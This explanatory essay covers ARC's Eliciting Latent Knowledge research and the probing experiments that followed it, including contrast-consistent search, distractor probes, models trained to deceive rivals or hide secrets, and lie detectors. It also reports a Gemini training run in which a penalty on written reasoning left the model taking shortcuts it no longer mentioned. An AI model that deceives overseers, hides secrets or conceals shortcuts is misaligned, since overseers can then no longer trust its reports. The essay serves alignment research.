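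So the breaker doesn't win automatically, but Christiano agreed that he had to use discretion. He could keep asking for details until he had specified all of a model's billion parameters. Instead, he asks a limited number of questions and then accepts that the story is plausible enough. Shah said he couldn't yet reproduce these judgements, but added that this was a comment on his own ability, not on the method's quality. The method still has a problem if two competent people can play the same round and disagree about who won.

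The low bar doesn't explain Christiano's own decisions very well either. He told Shah there had probably always been some story about how iterated amplification could fail. Yet until mid-2017 he thought something like it might work without too many big changes. He said there is no clean line between changing an algorithm a lot and replacing it. A failure story could show him that the current version was broken, but he still had to decide whether the idea was worth repairing.

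Someone else pointed out that the method depends on how strict the players are about plausibility. Strict players would consider only likely failures, as most engineers do, while lax players would consider anything logically and physically possible. Christiano didn't think the players had to draw a firm line. He hoped that the most plausible remaining failure would become less and less plausible until it was obviously absurd. That would be a useful measure of progress, but it requires estimates of how plausible the failures are, which ARC didn't try to make in the contest.

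Christiano also allows new assumptions that help the builder, and he may throw out failure stories that violate them. An example is the strategy-stealing assumption, which is roughly that people with aligned AI can copy whatever an unaligned AI might do to gain influence. A reader asked whether he would also assume that a trained predictor rarely makes dangerous mistakes. That's a fair question, because with enough convenient assumptions he would be studying the typical case instead of the worst one.

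### Two readings of cryptography

Christiano's main precedent for his method is the beginning of modern cryptography. Cryptographers told stories about how someone might learn something about a secret, and gradually turned these stories into definitions such as semantic security. A cipher is semantically secure if seeing an encrypted message gives an eavesdropper practically no help in working out anything about the original.

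An equivalent definition uses a game. The attacker chooses two messages of the same length, receives an encrypted copy of one of them, picked at random, and guesses which one it is. The cipher is secure if, for every attacker with realistic computing power, the quantity

|P(correct guess) − ½|

is negligible. Suppose that anyone can encrypt messages with a public key, and that the same message always comes out the same way. The attacker can then encrypt both messages and see which one matches, so the cipher is insecure, even if nobody can work backwards from the encrypted text. This follows from the definition, and nobody has to decide whether the attack is plausible.

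ELK has no comparable definition, since people still have to judge what a model knows. The nearest thing is a theorem that Friedl, Ward and colleagues published in 2026, which generalises ARC's examples about rewarding behaviour. Christiano concedes that most of theoretical computer science moves past the informal stage quickly. A theorist who thinks an algorithm will struggle with two dense clusters joined by two edges can write down the whole graph, but nobody can write down a whole world. In 2021 he replied that very few people were taking his approach, so it might not yet have taken longer than a new area usually does.

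One reader drew the opposite lesson from cryptography, whose history had made them much more pessimistic about alignment, partly because proofs of security can depend on the wrong definitions or assumptions. Christiano replied that theorists can usually describe attacks that a security proof doesn't cover, and that the people who build systems often don't care enough to prevent them. He expected that theorists had foreseen the attacks in the reader's examples, at least for systems they had examined formally. He also doubted the analogy, because he saw alignment as more about not creating an adversary in the first place.

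Christiano said he might become more pessimistic if he saw concrete cases where people's analyses had been wrong in subtle and surprising ways. Historians of cryptography could look for such cases, so at least one of his reasons for confidence can be checked against evidence. The two discussed using SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, as a test. Christiano only skimmed a theoretical analysis of it and guessed that its authors knew about attacks their model left out, so the test was inconclusive.

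Cryptographers also trust a cipher partly because nobody has found a way to break it. RSA is secure only if nobody can factor large numbers efficiently, and people accepted this assumption partly because so many had tried and failed. ARC would accept a training strategy on similar grounds. But factoring is a precisely defined problem, and far more people have worked on it than on ELK.

Wei Dai, a longtime participant in online alignment discussions, had raised a related worry about Christiano's earlier research on learning to reason from humans. He suspected it looked more promising than a rival approach only because fewer people had criticized it. The ELK contest attracted much more attention, but it rewarded proposed strategies, and an entrant could win without asking whether the builder–breaker game was a good way to find them.

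### If no solution exists

Worst-case ELK may be impossible. According to a reply in the discussion of the ELK report, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was quite sceptical that a solution existed. It preferred to encourage ways of building AI that thinks more like a person, so that people would have less to translate. ARC, by contrast, wants a solution that works even if the predictor thinks in a completely alien way.

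Christiano based his optimism on what he called "a soup of optimistic intuitions", and said it would be crazy to be confident because of them. He wouldn't expect anyone to design a bridge that stays up in the worst case. But if he wrote a program and it began searching for ingenious ways to kill him, he would feel that he had made an avoidable mistake, as with badly insecure software. A critic objected that this failure is what happens by default, and that nobody can yet give a programmer detailed enough instructions for avoiding it. I think the critic has the stronger argument about how much weight to give Christiano's intuition, because it is hard to know that a mistake is avoidable until someone can identify it.

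His other argument is that people who work on theoretical problems surprisingly often either solve them or find out why they can't. The computer scientist Nancy Lynch recommends alternating between trying to do a task and trying to prove it impossible, since someone who tries only to prove impossibility may be wasting their time on a task that can be done. ARC's game has the same structure, and ARC would count a convincing impossibility result as a success.

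*How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective* contains a small example of how such a result might begin. Let *d* mean that the diamond is present, and let *h*₁ and *h*₂ mean that somebody has hacked the first or the second camera. Each camera shows a diamond if the diamond is there or if somebody has hacked that camera:

*x* = *d* OR *h*₁

*y* = *d* OR *h*₂

A good reporter answers *d*. A reporter that answers "*x* AND *y*" is bad, because it says the diamond is safe whenever both cameras show it, including when somebody has hacked both. Now suppose that a single hack, *h*, affects both cameras:

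*x* = *d* OR *h*

*y* = *d* OR *h*

Swapping *d* and *h* doesn't change these formulas. A method that uses only the formulas therefore can't distinguish the diamond from the hack, so it can't reliably produce the good reporter.

The essay looks for what the example left out rather than concluding that ELK is impossible, since people can tell diamonds from hacked cameras and must be using some further information. That seems right, because ELK is supposed to be a problem where the correct answer is clear. But it also makes it hard to show that ELK is impossible, because ARC looks for a new strategy when a simple example defeats one, and may decide that the example was too simple if it defeats them all.

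### Feedback without experiments

A theorist who never runs experiments may take a long time to discover mistakes. Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, another alignment organization, raised a version of this worry with Christiano in December 2022. He argued that people are bad at getting feedback on abstract concepts and bad at agreeing about them. He also expected methods that work in the laboratory to fail once AI systems can use the internet and other tools, because the systems might start storing what they know in new ways.

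Christiano thought that most plausible approaches to alignment offer much better feedback than this. If a method depends on understanding a model's internals, for example, researchers can check whether they understand the internals of models that aren't yet dangerous. This is a good defence of alignment research in general, but it helps worst-case ELK less, because success on today's models wouldn't show that a method works no matter how a model reasons.

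*How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective* gives a more specific defence. It admits that feedback from the real world is harder to get in theoretical work, but says theorists can still test their ideas against toy examples and calculations. For instance, "*a* AND *b*" means the same as "NOT (NOT *a* OR NOT *b*)", so an algorithm that treats them differently has probably gone wrong. The essay also advises researchers to alternate between proposing algorithms and looking for failures, and its author would start to worry after about three days of doing only one.

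The essay quotes the mathematician Terence Tao on how people solve major problems. They find a method that works in simple cases and discover which property it depends on. Then they find cases without that property, where the method fails, and look for another, perhaps in a different field. After some years they may have several methods that together cover every case. The teacher in Lakatos's dialogue does something similar, since each failure reveals a condition that the proof needs.

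By this standard, the 2021 report describes an early stage of the work. The essay calls most of the report's proposals "potshots", meaning attempts researchers make in case a problem is easier than it looks. ARC thought there was a real chance that one would work, but none did. The hard work was supposed to come afterwards, with examples simple enough to solve by hand. So it would be unfair to judge the whole method by these proposals, but their failure isn't evidence that the later stages work either.

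Toy examples can show that an idea is inconsistent, but not that it applies to real networks. Christiano wanted theoretical and experimental work to go on at the same time, because he expected any strategy to depend on quantities that would have to be measured, such as whether it makes training 1.01 or 101 times as expensive. He also thought there was perhaps a 50 per cent chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and that only empirical work would matter. Other researchers soon started testing ideas related to ELK on language models.

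### The forecasts of 2021

Worst-case theory may not predict much about AI systems, but ARC did make predictions about its own research. In 2021 Christiano gave a 25 to 50 per cent chance that researchers could find an alignment strategy that looked sound, meaning that nobody could tell a plausible story in which it produced an AI that deceives people and resists correction. ARC hasn't found one so far, but the forecast had no deadline and implied a 50 to 75 per cent chance of failure.

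Christiano and colleagues did set a deadline for ELK. By the end of 2022, they hoped to be much closer to either solving it or understanding its difficulty. They didn't find a solution. On 11 December 2022, Christiano still described his work as focused on cases where an AI understands something but doesn't use that knowledge to answer questions, the problem they had posed in their report a year earlier.

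The other half of the forecast is harder to judge. ARC had by then released a paper on an open mathematical problem that it described as central to its approach to ELK. Having a more precise problem to work on was some progress. But a problem that may help solve ELK doesn't necessarily explain why ELK is hard, and ARC had said after the contest that it hadn't found a core obstruction. I think this half of the forecast was partly correct, though ARC never said what would have made it wrong.

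Failed attempts can also lower the odds that a solution exists, even though they can't refute it. Christiano gave about even odds in December 2021, and one of ARC's researchers put the chance at about a third after the contest. Let *q* be the chance that ARC would already have found a solution if there were one. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a solution exists after a failed search as

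(1 − *q*) / (2 − *q*)

This equals one third when *q* is one half. So if the failed search were the only reason for the lower figure, ARC would have to think the search had an even chance of finding a solution if one existed. The two figures may reflect different people's opinions, so the exact value of *q* deserves little weight. But under the same assumptions, a second, equally thorough search that failed would reduce the chance to one in five, and a third to one in nine.

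## Experiments on language models that grew out of ELK

ARC's players had to imagine both the predictor and the reporter. From late 2022, other researchers tried to build something like a reporter for real language models. These models, the neural networks behind chatbots, learn by predicting text. They can contain a correct answer and still write a false one, for example because they imitate people who make mistakes. To test a method, researchers can choose questions whose answers they know, withhold those answers from the method, and check what it finds against them.

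### Looking for truth without labels

ARC's baseline fails because its labels come from people who can be fooled. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to do without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), searches a model's activations for a direction that assigns opposite truth values to a statement and its negation.

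It starts with yes-or-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" and writes each one out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". The language model processes both versions, and the researchers record its activations for each. They subtract the average for all the "Yes" versions from every "Yes" version, and do the same for "No", so that the method doesn't simply find the last word. Then they train a probe, a small classifier that turns activations into a probability that a statement is true. If the probe gives the two versions probabilities *p*⁺ and *p*⁻, its loss on that question is

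[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term is small if the probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second stops the probe from giving 0.5 for everything. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while one that gives 0.5 twice has a loss of 0.25. The loss can be computed without knowing the correct answer.

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten sets of questions. They left one model out of the averages because it had been trained on most of the questions. On the other five, CCS was right 71.2 per cent of the time. The models' own answers were right 67.2 per cent of the time, after a correction for favouring one answer, and a probe trained with the correct labels reached 83.7 per cent.

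The more interesting test used prompts that began with several wrongly answered questions, to induce more mistakes. One model's accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, but the accuracy of CCS rose slightly, from 82.1 to 83.8. ELK aims for this kind of result, in which the probe stays accurate when the model's answers get worse. The prompts didn't mislead most of the other models, though, so the demonstration depends mainly on one model.

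CCS resembles the penalty on inconsistent answers in ARC's 2021 report, where the breaker replied that a dishonest reporter might be consistent too. Burns and colleagues were more optimistic, arguing that few other features of a language model would be consistent in the way truth is. Others could test this claim.

### Bananas, sheds and Alice

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues refuted the claim by proving that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy the formula perfectly. Vikrant Varma had entered the ELK contest, and his co-author Rohin Shah had questioned Christiano about his failure stories.

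The proof takes one line. Let *h* be 1 for questions that have some property and 0 for the rest, and let the probe output *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h*. The loss is then

[*h* − (1 − (1 − *h*))]² + min(*h*, 1 − *h*)² = 0

The property could be "the answer is yes" or, equally, "the question has an even number of letters". The proof shows only that such probes exist. Training might never find them, and a simple probe might be unable to represent them, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments.

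In the first, they asked Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, whether film reviews were positive or negative, and randomly added either "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of each prompt. The accuracy of CCS and two other methods that use no labels fell to 50 per cent, no better than guessing. Many of the CCS probes had instead learned to distinguish prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed", which they did perfectly.

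Next they replaced the random word with an opinion. The prompt described Alice as an expert on film reviews and said, at random, that she thought the review was positive or negative. The probes now predicted what Alice thought. In a third experiment, the prompt showed Alice sorting other texts by topic but didn't state her opinion of the text in question. She sorted correctly except when the topic was a company, which she always got wrong because she disliked capitalism. Nearly half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer about new companies while staying accurate on other topics. The other two methods mostly still gave the right topic.

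These probes closely resemble human simulators, since they were supposed to find what the model knows but found what somebody else would say. Farquhar and colleagues expect better methods to have the same problem. A model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what different people believe, and those beliefs can be as consistent as knowledge.

These experiments also call for caution, because when the prompt states Alice's opinion, a probe could succeed just by checking whether the word "positive" or "negative" matches the one at the end, without representing any beliefs. ARC's human simulator has to work out what a person would conclude from the evidence, which is a harder task. A probe trained with correct labels also worked well in all of these experiments, so the truth was still in the activations, but nothing in a method without labels favored it over Alice's opinion.

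Later work could try to remove the distractions first. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains why CCS's own adjustment, subtracting the averages, isn't enough. The subtraction removes the most prominent difference between the two versions, the word at the end, but the next most prominent difference may not be knowledge either.

### Diamonds in code

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turned the SmartVault into short Python programs. Each program puts a "Diamond" object in a vault, lets a protector and a robber act on it, and prints three measurements: the greatest shine of anything in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's description of its contents includes the word "Diamond".

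In one program the robber takes the diamond, but a rock of the same hardness stays behind, and other lines of code keep the shine and the description at their old values. All three measurements therefore indicate that the diamond is safe. A language model that predicts the measurements stands in for ARC's predictor, and the task is to turn it into a classifier that detects whether the diamond is really there.

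The training set has 5,000 trusted programs, made from simple actions for which the measurements are always right, and 20,000 untrusted ones. Ten per cent of the untrusted programs fool all three measurements, but they aren't labelled as doing so. This recreates the problem from the first round of ARC's game on a small scale, because a classifier trained only on the trusted programs can score perfectly on them either by detecting the diamond or by predicting that all three measurements will look good.

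Roger and colleagues turned ARC's scenario into a benchmark of four such datasets. In one, GPT-4 wrote stories about an AI that must earn a certain profit and sometimes plans to fool the auditor instead. Their techniques beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but left a good deal of room for improvement. The researchers put the tampering in by hand, so the benchmark can't show how a model that had learned to tamper would behave. Other researchers can still use it to compare methods, whether or not anyone solves ELK.

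### Alice is right and Bob is wrong

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues trained language models to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned a character named Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it mentioned Bob. In arithmetic, for example, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, so he agrees that 34 + 25 = 69. They trained 96 of these "quirky" models, one for each combination of eight base models and twelve kinds of question.

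The researchers then trained probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. They point out that a probe trained this way might learn to find either the correct answer or whatever the model was about to say, because the two are the same on Alice's prompts.

They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen true statement than to a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5, and ranking everything backwards scores 0. In the hardest test, the probes learned only from Alice's easiest questions and had to handle Bob's hardest. A probe trained to follow Bob's mistakes scored 0.53, and one trained on the truth in Alice's prompts scored 0.87. The best probe in the test scored 0.79, so it recovered about

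(0.79 − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53)

of the gap, or roughly three quarters. Without the jump from easy to hard questions, the best method recovered 89 per cent.

The researchers also tried a simple form of mechanistic anomaly detection, an idea Christiano had published in late 2022. They ignored the answers and flagged prompts on which the probes' outputs looked unusual. They trained the detector on Alice's easy questions as examples of normal behavior, and it distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95.

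These results are good news for builders, since the models kept track of the truth even while they gave Bob's answers. They also help show what the impossibility theorems of 2026 cover. Besides the theorem about perfect feedback, Friedl and colleagues prove that if graders make mistakes an AI can learn to predict, every robustly capable AI will copy the graders instead of being honest. Bob's training data contained such mistakes, and the models learned to make them. But the theorem concerns an AI's answers and doesn't settle whether the truth can be recovered from its activations.

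CCS did worse than the probes that used labels. It recovered 54 per cent of the gap when the researchers trained it on Alice's easy questions, but only 15 per cent when they trained it on all the questions. This removes much of the appeal of CCS, which was supposed to be able to learn from questions nobody could answer because it doesn't need labels.

The results also depended on which layer the probe read. Probes on the middle layers usually tracked the truth, but those on later layers sometimes tracked what the model was about to output.

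### A probe that ranks the truth backwards

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) examined this second possibility in a simple game. The prompt gives a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. Each prompt also assigns a new letter to each value, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting which letter the model will write.

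Jayabahu trained some models with rewards and gave others only an instruction to deceive rivals. In the main reward scheme, a true answer to an ally earned 1 point and a false answer to a rival earned 1.5, while the opposite answers lost points. Jayabahu then trained probes to read the secret bit from the last layer and tested the probes on rivals' prompts.

The secret bit and the answer the game calls for are always equal with allies and opposite with rivals. A probe trained only on allies could therefore be tracking either one, and more data from allies would not show which. With rivals, a probe that scores *a* at detecting the secret bit must score 1 − *a* at detecting the answer the game calls for.

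| Model | False answers to rivals | Probe trained on allies only | Probe trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 9B, trained with rewards (three runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama 8B, trained with rewards | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen 14B, instructed to deceive | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Llama 8B, same answer to every rival | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral 7B, same answer to every rival | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

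In the first three rows, the probe trained on allies ranks the truth almost perfectly backwards. The last column shows that the model still represented the truth even where this probe scored 0.006. But in the last two rows, where the models had learned to give every rival the same answer, probes trained on allies mostly found the truth.

In another part of the experiment, Jayabahu gave one model 14 differently worded sets of instructions and compared a probe trained once with probes retrained for each wording. On one wording, both probes were perfectly accurate on prompts about allies, but on the same prompts about rivals, one scored 0.986 and the other 0.080. This result comes even closer to ARC's argument, because the direct translator and the human simulator are supposed to differ in this way.

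The owner of a SmartVault couldn't use the remedy in the last column. To train on both, Jayabahu needed rivals' prompts labelled with the truth, and ELK assumes nobody can label those cases. The probes trained on both also had about twice as many examples, which may explain some of the improvement. Because the prompt states the secret bit, a probe may be detecting the bit copied from the prompt rather than anything the model worked out. When the models had to infer the bit, none deceived rivals reliably enough for a proper test.

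In several of the models where the final-layer probe ranked falsehoods above truths, a probe trained on allies was perfect at earlier layers. Together with the results from Bob, this suggests that the truth is often easier to read before a model's output is settled. ARC's 2021 report proposed a similar idea, penalizing reporters that rely on the predictor's later conclusions. Neither experiment tests that penalty, and the careful thief might still defeat it, but the results make the builder's idea look more promising.

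### Getting a model to tell its secret

Looking inside a model isn't always the best way to find out what it knows. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to use a secret while refusing to reveal it. One gives hints about a word, such as "gold", without writing it. Another follows instructions hidden in Base64, a way of encoding data as ordinary characters, but won't say what they are. The third answers questions as if it knows the user's gender, but denies knowing it.

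The researchers first checked that the models had learned their secrets. For instance, they gave the third model questions whose correct answers depended on the user's gender, and it did far better than a model without the secret. Then they gave the results of various techniques to a smaller language model, the auditor, and had it guess each secret. It got one guess at the word or the gender and five at the hidden instruction.

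Some techniques used the model's activations. One converts the activations in a middle layer into the words they would predict, and another separates them into features that people can interpret. Both consistently helped the auditor. But the two techniques that worked best needed no access to the activations. In one, the researchers wrote the beginning of the model's reply, for example "My secret is:", and let the model continue. In the other, they had the model write the user's side of the conversation, where its training to keep secrets was less likely to apply.

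These tricks depend on how the researchers hid the secret. They had trained the model to conceal, mainly when answering as an assistant, something it could already put into words. A human simulator doesn't conceal anything. If someone began its answer with "The diamond is", it would finish the sentence with whatever a person watching the video would believe. The experiment is therefore more useful to auditors who suspect a model of hiding something than to a builder who needs a way to translate what a model knows into human language.

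Experiments like these make "know", one of ARC's vaguer terms, more definite. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses the rule that a reply is a lie if the researchers told the model to deceive and it gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise gets right. The rule only works where the researchers know the answer, but in those cases two people can't easily disagree about the outcome.

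The tests also score probes on whether they find the truth, which is slightly different from what a model believes. Friedl and colleagues call an answer honest if it is the one the AI considers most probable. They prove that, in suitable environments, an AI with enough ability and information is honest exactly when its answers are true. If a weaker model holds a mistaken belief, a probe that correctly reports that belief would be scored as wrong.

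Much of the current work on lie detectors tests whether they work on kinds of lies they weren't trained on. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute* trains probes on lies told on request and tests them on three other kinds, including a game in which a model claims the opposite of how it describes itself. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tests eight earlier probes on models playing characters who contradict the facts, and lists role-play among the cases where the detectors fail. Farquhar and colleagues had raised the same problem three years earlier with the example of Alice.

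### A penalty on written reasoning

Google described a more accidental experiment in October 2026. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also acted by mistake on the model's written reasoning, the notes it makes before it answers. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

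Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from the full safety report, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). The run was small and was not part of any production model. Signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26 per cent, so the model was taking more shortcuts while writing about them less. In a similar run where training had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

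The SmartVault fails in much the same way, but Google's accident isn't a test of ELK's counterexamples. Those concern what a reporter learns from training meant to make it honest, and Google's model had no reporter. The penalty discouraged the model from mentioning shortcuts whether or not it was being honest, so one would expect it to mention them less even without the idea of a human simulator. Google could also find the unmentioned shortcuts by examining the solutions, which overseers in ELK can't do.

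### What these results say about the worst case

ARC anticipated a real problem when it described the human simulator. Roger and colleagues built a benchmark around the idea, Farquhar and colleagues found probes that predicted the opinion of a character named Alice, and Jayabahu measured two probes that diverged in the way ARC had described.

ARC deserves only part of the credit, because the difficulty is more general than ELK. Farquhar and colleagues compare their result to earlier work on finding the separate factors behind data, which seems to be impossible without labels. ARC also never said when to expect training to produce the bad reporter. Probes trained on Alice recovered most of the truth from Bob, probes trained on allies ranked it backwards, and the 2021 report is compatible with both results. This supports the complaint that worst-case theory makes no predictions. Burns and colleagues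 did make a testable claim, which turned out to be wrong.

Experiments can still help the breaker directly, because once a method has failed in an experiment, nobody has to argue about whether that failure is plausible. Farquhar and colleagues' proof is even stronger by ARC's standards, because it rules out every method that relies only on a statement and its negation having opposite answers, including methods nobody has tried.

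Successes are much weaker evidence. A method that fails on a fraction *p* of some population of models would work on all of *n* models chosen at random from it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*, so a perfect record on 96 models would still be compatible with failure in about 3 per cent of cases. ARC later worked on a related problem, and ran an experiment on estimating the probability of outputs too rare to show up in samples. The calculation also assumes that the next model comes from the same population, but ARC is most worried about models more capable than any that researchers have tested.

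These experiments also avoid what ARC considered a large part of the problem, which is eliciting knowledge from a model that lacks the relevant human concept, such as that of a diamond. Language models are likely to acquire human concepts because they learn from human writing, and the questions in these studies are about things like film reviews and sums. Friedl and colleagues likewise assume that the AI and its developers use the same variables.

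Average-case experiments can measure whether ARC's pessimistic assumptions are coming true. One of these assumptions is that translation gets more complicated as predictors grow. A linear probe, which only adds up activations with fixed weights, is about as simple as a translator can be. Mallen and colleagues used only linear probes and found that they recovered more of the truth from more capable models, with sizes from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. On these questions, at least, translation showed no sign of getting harder. That doesn't refute ARC, but the same measurement on much larger models could show whether the trend lasts.

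## The turn to heuristic explanations in 2022

In 2021 ARC was looking for a way to train a truthful reporter. By the end of 2022 it had largely set the reporter aside and was instead asking why the predictor forecasts a picture of a diamond.

The question came from ARC's favourite unfinished idea in the 2021 report, which was to reward a reporter for being consistent for the right reasons. In November 2022, Christiano wrote in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* that the work had shifted almost entirely to this approach over the previous year.

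The earlier penalties had relied on side effects of honesty, which a dishonest reporter could share. Looking at the reasons behind a reporter's answers would distinguish the two directly. Christiano also saw a practical advantage, because he thought existing models were too easy a test of ELK but already posed hard problems of telling apart two mechanisms behind the same behaviour. For example, a character in a story might answer a question wrongly because the language model lacks the answer, or because the model is portraying a character who doesn't know it.

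An algorithm can only use reasons if someone defines them precisely, and ARC doubted that either existing approach would be enough. Interpretability research aims to help people understand what a network is doing, but some networks may work in ways people can't understand. Formal verification requires proofs, which are a very high standard even for small networks. ARC wanted something in between, an argument that a computer can check but that might still be wrong. It came to call such arguments heuristic explanations.

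### Counting twin primes

Mathematicians already argue this way when they can't find a proof. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, take their main example from the twin prime conjecture, which is that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13.

Near a large number *n*, about one number in ln *n* is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. If "*n* is prime" had nothing to do with "*n* + 2 is prime", both would be true with probability

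1/(ln *n*)²

Nobody knows how to calculate the real probability, so this is a first guess. It follows the presumption of independence: if you have estimates for two things and know nothing about how they are related, you treat them as unrelated and revise the estimate when someone points out a connection.

Here there is an obvious connection, because if *n* is odd then so is *n* + 2. Two unrelated numbers are both odd a quarter of the time, but *n* and *n* + 2 are both odd half the time, so the estimate should double. Divisibility by 3 pushes the other way. Two unrelated numbers both avoid being multiples of 3 with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. But *n* and *n* + 2 both avoid it only when *n* leaves a remainder of 2, which happens a third of the time, so the estimate changes by a factor of (1/3)/(4/9) = 3/4. For any odd prime *p*, the factor is

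(1 − 2/*p*) / (1 − 1/*p*)²

| Structure noticed | Factor | Estimate as a multiple of 1/(ln *n*)² |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 |
| Divisibility by 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Divisibility by 3 | 3/4 | 1.5 |
| Divisibility by 5 | 15/16 | 1.41 |
| Divisibility by 7 | 35/36 | 1.37 |
| Divisibility by every prime | – | 1.32 |

Adding up 1.32/(ln *n*)² over the numbers below a million gives an estimate of about 8,250 pairs of twin primes, very close to the actual 8,169. The uncorrected formula gives only about 6,250.

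The twin prime conjecture still had not been proved in September 2026. The best result by then was that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 186 apart, which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra proved that month, as the Chinese outlet 新智元 reported in *张益唐孪生素数猜想，被GPT-6破新纪录* (2026).

The presumption of independence can also fail badly. When applied to whether *n* and *n* + 1 are prime, it predicts with probability 1 that both are prime for infinitely many *n*. But one of the two numbers is always even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3. Christiano and colleagues explain that the probabilities account for bad luck but not for the possibility that someone will notice a connection.

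They also describe a failure that took more work to correct. Fermat's last theorem says that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s, but mathematicians had settled the case of cubes centuries earlier. For cubes, the presumption of independence predicts about three solutions with *a* and *b* up to a million. There are none, which would happen by chance about 5 per cent of the time. The prediction fails because the solutions aren't independent. A formula turns any solution into a larger one, and analysis shows that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one through this formula. So if there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the estimated chance that a solution exists drops from 1 to 0.

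Sometimes a later proof supports the original guess. Some whole numbers have an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and others have an odd number. If coin tosses decided which, one kind would typically outnumber the other by about √*N* among the first *N* numbers. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that the difference never grows much faster than √*N*. The mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the hypothesis in November 2026, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

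### Heuristic estimators

Christiano and colleagues wanted a general procedure that would accept arguments like these, whatever the subject. They call it a heuristic estimator. It takes a mathematical expression *X* and a set of arguments π₁, …, πₙ, and returns a best guess at the value of *X*, written

Ẽ(*X*, π₁, …, πₙ)

A heuristic estimator always gives an answer, even with no arguments, and revises it as arguments come in, whereas a proof checker gives no result until it has a complete proof. ARC wanted the estimator to have six properties.

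| Property | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Constants | The estimate of a known number is that number |
| Linearity | Ẽ(*aX* + *bY*) = *a*Ẽ(*X*) + *b*Ẽ(*Y*), given the same arguments |
| Respect for proofs | If someone can prove that *X* ≥ 0, some argument keeps the estimate at 0 or above, whatever other arguments people add |
| Irrelevant arguments | An argument that has no bearing on *X* doesn't change the estimate |
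| Repetition and order | Repeating or reordering arguments doesn't change the estimate |
| Presumption of independence | Ẽ(*XY*) = Ẽ(*X*)Ẽ(*Y*) unless an argument connects *X* and *Y* |

ARC knew of no estimator with all six properties. Its best attempt, cumulant propagation, had all but respect for proofs. Cumulants are averages, covariances (which measure how far two quantities vary together) and similar measures for larger groups of quantities. The method goes through a computation one step at a time, tracks the cumulants specified in the arguments, and treats the rest as zero.

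That last assumption causes trouble. Suppose *X*, *Y* and *Z* all have average 0 and variance 1. The covariance of *X* and *Y* is 0.9, and so is that of *Y* and *Z*, but no argument says to track the covariance of *X* and *Z*. Cumulant propagation then estimates the average of (*X* − 2*Y* + *Z*)² as

1 + 4 + 1 − 4(0.9) − 4(0.9) + 2(0) = −1.2

It's easy to prove that a square can't be negative, so the estimator has failed to respect a proof. Since *X* and *Z* both vary closely with *Y*, a better guess for the missing covariance is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which makes the estimate 0.42. But for larger groups of quantities, ARC knew of no repair that didn't make the method exponentially slower. Replacing negative answers with 0 would throw away information and could break linearity.

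Sampling would avoid this problem, but ARC didn't think it explained anything. If a circuit outputs 1 on a thousand random inputs, it probably outputs 1 on nearly all inputs. But sampling uses only the circuit's outputs, so it would give the same result if someone had scrambled the circuit's workings. ARC wanted an estimator that worked from the structure of the computation, and later framed this goal as competing directly with sampling.

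A valid argument can make even a good estimator less accurate. Suppose *A*, *B* and *C* are each +1 or −1, and nothing favours either value. The estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that *A* = 1 raises the estimate to 1, but if *B* and *C* are both −1, the sum is −1, so the new estimate is further off. Someone who chooses which arguments to present can do this on purpose, and Christiano and colleagues give examples where even a debate never settles on the right value. They think the problem is confined to badly behaved quantities, and say that if it weren't, it would call the whole project into question.

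ARC's *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) later added to the list of properties the requirement that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. The requirement is sensible, but adding it meant that ARC was still working out what it wanted two years after posing the problem.

### The no-coincidence principle

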